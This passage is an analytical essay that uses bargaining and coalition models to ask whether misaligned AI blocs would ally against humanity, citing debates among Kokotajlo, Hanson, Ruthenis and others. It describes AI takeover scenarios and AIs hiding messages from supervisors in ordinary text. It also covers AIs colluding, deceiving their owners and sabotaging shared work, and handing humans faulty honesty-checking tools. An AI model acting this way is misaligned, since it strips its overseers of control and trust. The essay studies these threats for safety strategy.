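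This disadvantage could hurt humans even if the blocs did need them. Suppose two AI blocs have 50 votes each and humans have 1, so that any two of the three can win. In Baron and Ferejohn's bargaining model, each expects a third of the sum if all three are equally likely to propose. Now let humans propose with probability p, let the blocs share the remaining chances equally, and let a fraction d of the sum survive each delay. Humans then expect

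p(1 − d/2) / (1 − d + pd/2),

as long as this is less than a third. If each delay destroys a tenth of the sum and humans make one proposal in a hundred, they expect about 5 per cent. If they never propose, they expect nothing, although either bloc could use their vote to win. Refusing an offer only brings another offer of the same kind after a costly delay, so humans accept very little. In a more open negotiation the blocs might bid against each other for human support, which would raise its price.

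The same essay describes other ways AIs might coordinate. Very good reasoners might all reason alike, so each could predict the others from its own thinking and cooperate without communicating. AIs could also hide messages in ordinary text, where human supervisors would not notice them. These methods might help AIs agree to cooperate, but they would still have to agree on how to divide the gains. The essay also concedes that while the AIs were building a joint successor, any of them might try to sabotage the work for its own benefit.

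### The colonial comparison

Kokotajlo compares humans to the peoples whom rival European powers colonized. He made the comparison in about 2019 and repeated it in June 2022 in *Linkpost*, which discusses an essay by the economist Robin Hanson. The Europeans fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of the world more or less peacefully. A Native American leader who expected to benefit from the European balance of power by signing treaties and joining alliances would have been "disastrously wrong".

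Kokotajlo accepts that humans might join all but one of the AIs in attacking the last one, but he asks who the next victim would be. Since AIs would be gaining power quickly relative to humans, he expects that humans would eventually hinder their allies more than they helped them. An AI bloc at war would fight more freely if it did not have to avoid harming people. It might also find it easier to win human support with lies than with real concessions.

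The models of elimination give this argument some support, because a weak player's chance of survival depends heavily on how weak it is. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a null player with 5 per cent of the power was far more likely to survive than one with 1 per cent. An alliance that protects humans at first may therefore stop protecting them as their share of power shrinks, even if nobody breaks a promise.

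In *Linkpost*, a respondent, evidently Hanson, accepts that AIs could become powerful but doubts that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. Kokotajlo had compared humans to horses, which lost out to a species better at coordinating. The respondent objects that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse.

Kokotajlo answers by imagining an island called Atlantis. Its people hire and buy European workers from 1500 onwards, but their religion forbids them to learn European languages or understand European technology. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the Atlanteans 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in control, even though every European arrived as a servant or an employee.

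The story is a good answer to the claim that starting as servants would keep AIs obedient, but a weaker answer to the doubt about coalitions. The Europeans in Atlantis already share languages and customs that separate them from the islanders, so it is easy to imagine them taking the same side. AIs that served different owners might have less in common with each other than with the people they worked for. Kokotajlo argues that AIs would unite because, unless researchers solve the problem of giving them the right goals, they will want different things from humans, which makes an alliance against humans an obvious one to agree on.

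### Whether AIs would bargain better with each other

Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect AIs to coordinate better than humans. Humans coordinate far less well than is possible, so AIs could overtake them in this as in other skills. AIs may be able to read each other's source code. Human societies have also become better at coordinating over time, and AIs could continue the trend. People have managed many coups, so AIs only somewhat smarter and more rational than people might manage one too.

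These reasons are plausible, but there are also reasons on the other side. A program that can copy itself to any computer is hard to punish for breaking a promise. AIs may have a wider range of goals and ways of thinking than humans, which would make them less predictable to each other. Inspecting another AI's mind helps only if the inspector can find its goals in the network. If AIs could read each other so well, humans might be able to use some AIs to check others, although they would have to trust the AIs that reported the results.

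*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that AIs might merge into a single agent by combining their utility functions, the numerical scores by which each would rank possible outcomes. But an AI may have no explicit utility function to combine. Human control could also hinder a merger, because if people can shut down an AI or change its goals, they could do the same to another AI that merged with it.

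Humans even have one advantage as bargaining partners, because they can make promises through courts and contracts, which they already have reasons to uphold. An AI that plans to break the law and deceive its owners gives its fellow conspirators reason to doubt its promises. Revolutionary movements often turn on their own members for a similar reason, after destroying the institutions that held everyone to their word. Very capable AIs might solve this problem by ensuring that each kept enough power after a takeover to defend its share.

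Experiments with current models can test only part of this premise. If a model prefers text written by other models, or helps another model to cheat, that bias could matter in negotiations. But the premise is about AIs with conflicting goals and a great deal at stake. A full test would have to let models choose between a deal with another AI and a better deal with humans, and let each side break its promises. If a slightly better human offer overcame the bias towards other AIs, the bias would matter little.

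### What humans could offer one of the blocs

An AI with its own goals might see humans as just another possible partner. If two AIs and humans all want different things, coalition theory gives no reason to think the AIs are more likely to ally with each other than with humans. Defenders of the argument that humans would be unneeded reply that AIs can gain from working together even if they want different things. Two AIs that each wanted the whole universe would still rather remove humans and toss a coin for it than let humans switch them both off.

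In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden writes that several misaligned superintelligences (AIs whose goals conflict with human interests) would probably overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. A commenter called GideonF replies that one of three AIs might do better by using human resources to defeat the other two. In return, humans could let it keep, say, 80 per cent of everything, whereas an equal split among the AIs would give it a third.

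The offer's appeal depends on how much strength humans can add to the AI. Suppose the three AIs are equally strong, an agreement among them would certainly hold, and each cares only about its average share. An AI should then side with humans only if the alliance's chance of winning is more than 5/12, or about 42 per cent. If the AI blocs have 33 units each and humans have 1, the alliance has 34 units against 66, so it loses under majority rule. In a fight where each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, the alliance has a 34 per cent chance, which is still too low.

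To make the offer worthwhile, humans need more than an eighth of the total strength if the chances of winning are proportional to strength, about 19 per cent if they are proportional to its square, and more than a quarter if the stronger side always wins. An AI that the other two had already turned against would accept human help on worse terms, but with so little help it would probably still lose.

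Humans may have more to offer than their share of strength suggests if they act early. While they can still shut AI systems down, an AI can defeat the others without fighting them by revealing their conspiracy to humans. Its information and the humans' ability to shut systems down are each much more useful with the other. An AI that wants only modest resources might also help humans in return for a small share of the future rather than most of it.

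Finnveden agrees that the AI alliance is not certain, but doubts that humanity would credibly offer such a large share of all future resources. In the same discussion, Thane Ruthenis objects that humans could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they were no longer useful. Ruthenis adds that if humans asked it for tools to check its honesty, it would give them tools that did not work.

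The numbers support Ruthenis on what would happen after a victory. With the other two AIs gone, the winner would have 33 units to the humans' 1. It would be a dictator, and the balance of power would not make it hand over the promised 20 per cent. Humans would need a guarantee from outside the alliance, such as a third party that both sides feared, or an AI that kept promises for its own reasons.

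### Blocs that contain both humans and AIs

The calculations above put all humans in one bloc and all AIs in the others. At present, AI systems mostly work for companies, governments and individual users, so a powerful bloc is more likely to contain both humans and AIs. If people still control the AIs in that bloc, they can use the AIs' strength.

Human control of AI blocs could completely change the result. With three AI blocs of 33 and a separate human player of 1, humans have no power. If humans control one of the blocs, they have 34 units, and any two of the three sides can win together, so humans have a third of the power. If they control two blocs, they have 67 units and can decide everything. Human power then depends almost entirely on which AIs do what people want, rather than on how strong humans are without AI.

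However, the humans who control a bloc may not care about everyone else. Kokotajlo warned in the Rodriguez interview that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". If a company's executives or a government controlled the strongest AIs, the general public could become the player nobody needs, as powerless as in a world that AIs ruled. People outside the blocs could gain influence by joining one, but only if its rules gave them a say and its leaders could not easily change those rules.

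AIs might also form blocs according to how much they care about people. A comment on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs whose goals partly match human interests would tend to ally with each other, as the democracies did in the Second World War. The others might form an opposing coalition out of necessity and fight among themselves if they won. On this view, humans would not need to play hostile AIs off against each other, because some AIs would already have reasons to take the human side.

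The friendly coalition would need enough strength to win. Kokotajlo thinks an AI six months behind the leaders would probably be too weak to defend humanity. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one had an AI with good goals. He doubts this would happen, because the extra work of giving an AI good goals would probably put a company more than three months behind. Tom Davidson replies that even a six-month lag might be acceptable, since the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years to build. If Davidson is right, a friendly bloc could start weaker and still catch up before the decisive contest.

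### What a player that nobody needs might keep

A null player adds nothing to a winning coalition, but the winners may still have reasons to leave it alone. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model of war to humans and AIs. In this model, each side has some chance of winning everything, but fighting destroys resources, so both would usually prefer some peaceful division to war.

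Suppose humans have a 1 per cent chance of winning a war against all the AI blocs, and the blocs would lose 4 per cent of everything at stake by fighting it. The blocs would expect to end up with 95 per cent, so they would do better to let humans keep anything up to 5 per cent than to fight. Four of those five percentage points come from the damage humans could do, so humans could keep up to 4 per cent even if they were certain to lose.

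Goldstein limits the model to AIs roughly as powerful as humans. People who step on ant-hills do not negotiate with the ants, because the ants cannot do them enough harm to matter. He also expects bargains between humans and AIs to be fragile even when their power is comparable. If AIs are growing stronger, terms that satisfy them today may not satisfy them next year, and humans who foresee this might prefer to fight while they still have a chance. He suggests limiting increases in AI capabilities and letting AIs take part in democratic institutions, which could give them a peaceful way to pursue their goals.

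Trade might protect humans for a time. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, notes that an AI that wants human labour may find it cheaper and safer to pay for it than to take it by force. For this to happen, AIs must be strong enough to have that choice but not so strong that they can do every task better themselves. Bales also cites research which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many countries can make it more likely, because each partner matters less. If the same holds for AIs, several blocs that could trade with each other would have less reason to keep the peace with humans than a single AI would.

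A legal system shared with AIs might also protect humans. Hanson has compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have little labour to sell and depend on the law to protect their savings. Younger people have reasons to keep that law, because they will grow old too and because a government that robs the old may rob them next. AIs might have similar reasons, since newer models would make them obsolete. They would also have more to lose if the system collapsed if they had legal rights to own property and make contracts.

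AI blocs have another reason to want such a law, because mergers could leave some of them powerless. In the example with blocs of 34, 27, 19, 12 and 7 and humans at 1, only humans have no power under majority rule. If the two largest blocs merged, they would have 61, and the other three would become as powerless as humans. Those three, with 38 per cent of the weight between them, have good reason to oppose a custom of robbing the powerless. But they are not a majority, and they could ask for a law that protects only AIs, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. If blocs could merge their goals, they might not need law among themselves.

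A general law would be more likely to protect humans if excluding them were difficult. It might be difficult if humans and AIs owned companies together, held shares in each other's assets and used the same banks and courts. AIs could still rewrite the rules to leave humans out, but they would risk taking property from other AIs by mistake or starting disputes over what counted as human-owned. These risks might not stop a very capable coalition, but they would be greater than if humans and AIs kept their property apart.

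Finally, AI blocs might value humans without needing them. An AI could care about people directly, or want them for some purpose of its own, such as study or company. Suppose the bloc of 34 cares about humans and the others are indifferent. It cannot outvote the others alone, but if humans hold only 1 per cent of the resources, it could give the others an equal amount from its own share, leaving them no worse off than if they had robbed humans. The bloc would have to give up far more if humans had 1 per cent of the power but owned most of the land and capital, as in the city of mice.

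Being left alone is also different from having a say. Bales distinguishes losing control over the direction of civilisation from losing the ability to live a good life. Humans could live comfortably under a protective AI bloc and have no influence over what happened to the world. AIs that ignored humans might also endanger them by using up land, energy or other resources that people need.

### When the argument holds

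The argument can hold without all of its premises. Humans can be null even if the blocs negotiate poorly, provided the sizes of the blocs rule out a near-tie. A possible near-tie does not help humans if the blocs can always settle their differences without them. But the argument does require that humans are separate from every powerful bloc and that the winners have no reason to leave humans anything.

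The argument that humans would be unneeded is therefore most convincing for a late stage of AI development, when AIs run the economy without human labour, humans cannot switch them off or do them much damage, and no strong bloc cares about people or answers to them. A near-tie between blocs might then keep humans useful for a while, but each bloc would have reason to drop its human allies once it no longer needed them.

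The argument fails if people keep control of a bloc that the others need, or if AIs that care about humans are strong enough to protect them. It also fails while humans can make attackers lose more than they would gain. That ability will probably weaken as AIs improve, so humans would gain the most by using it early to secure control or guarantees that would outlast it.
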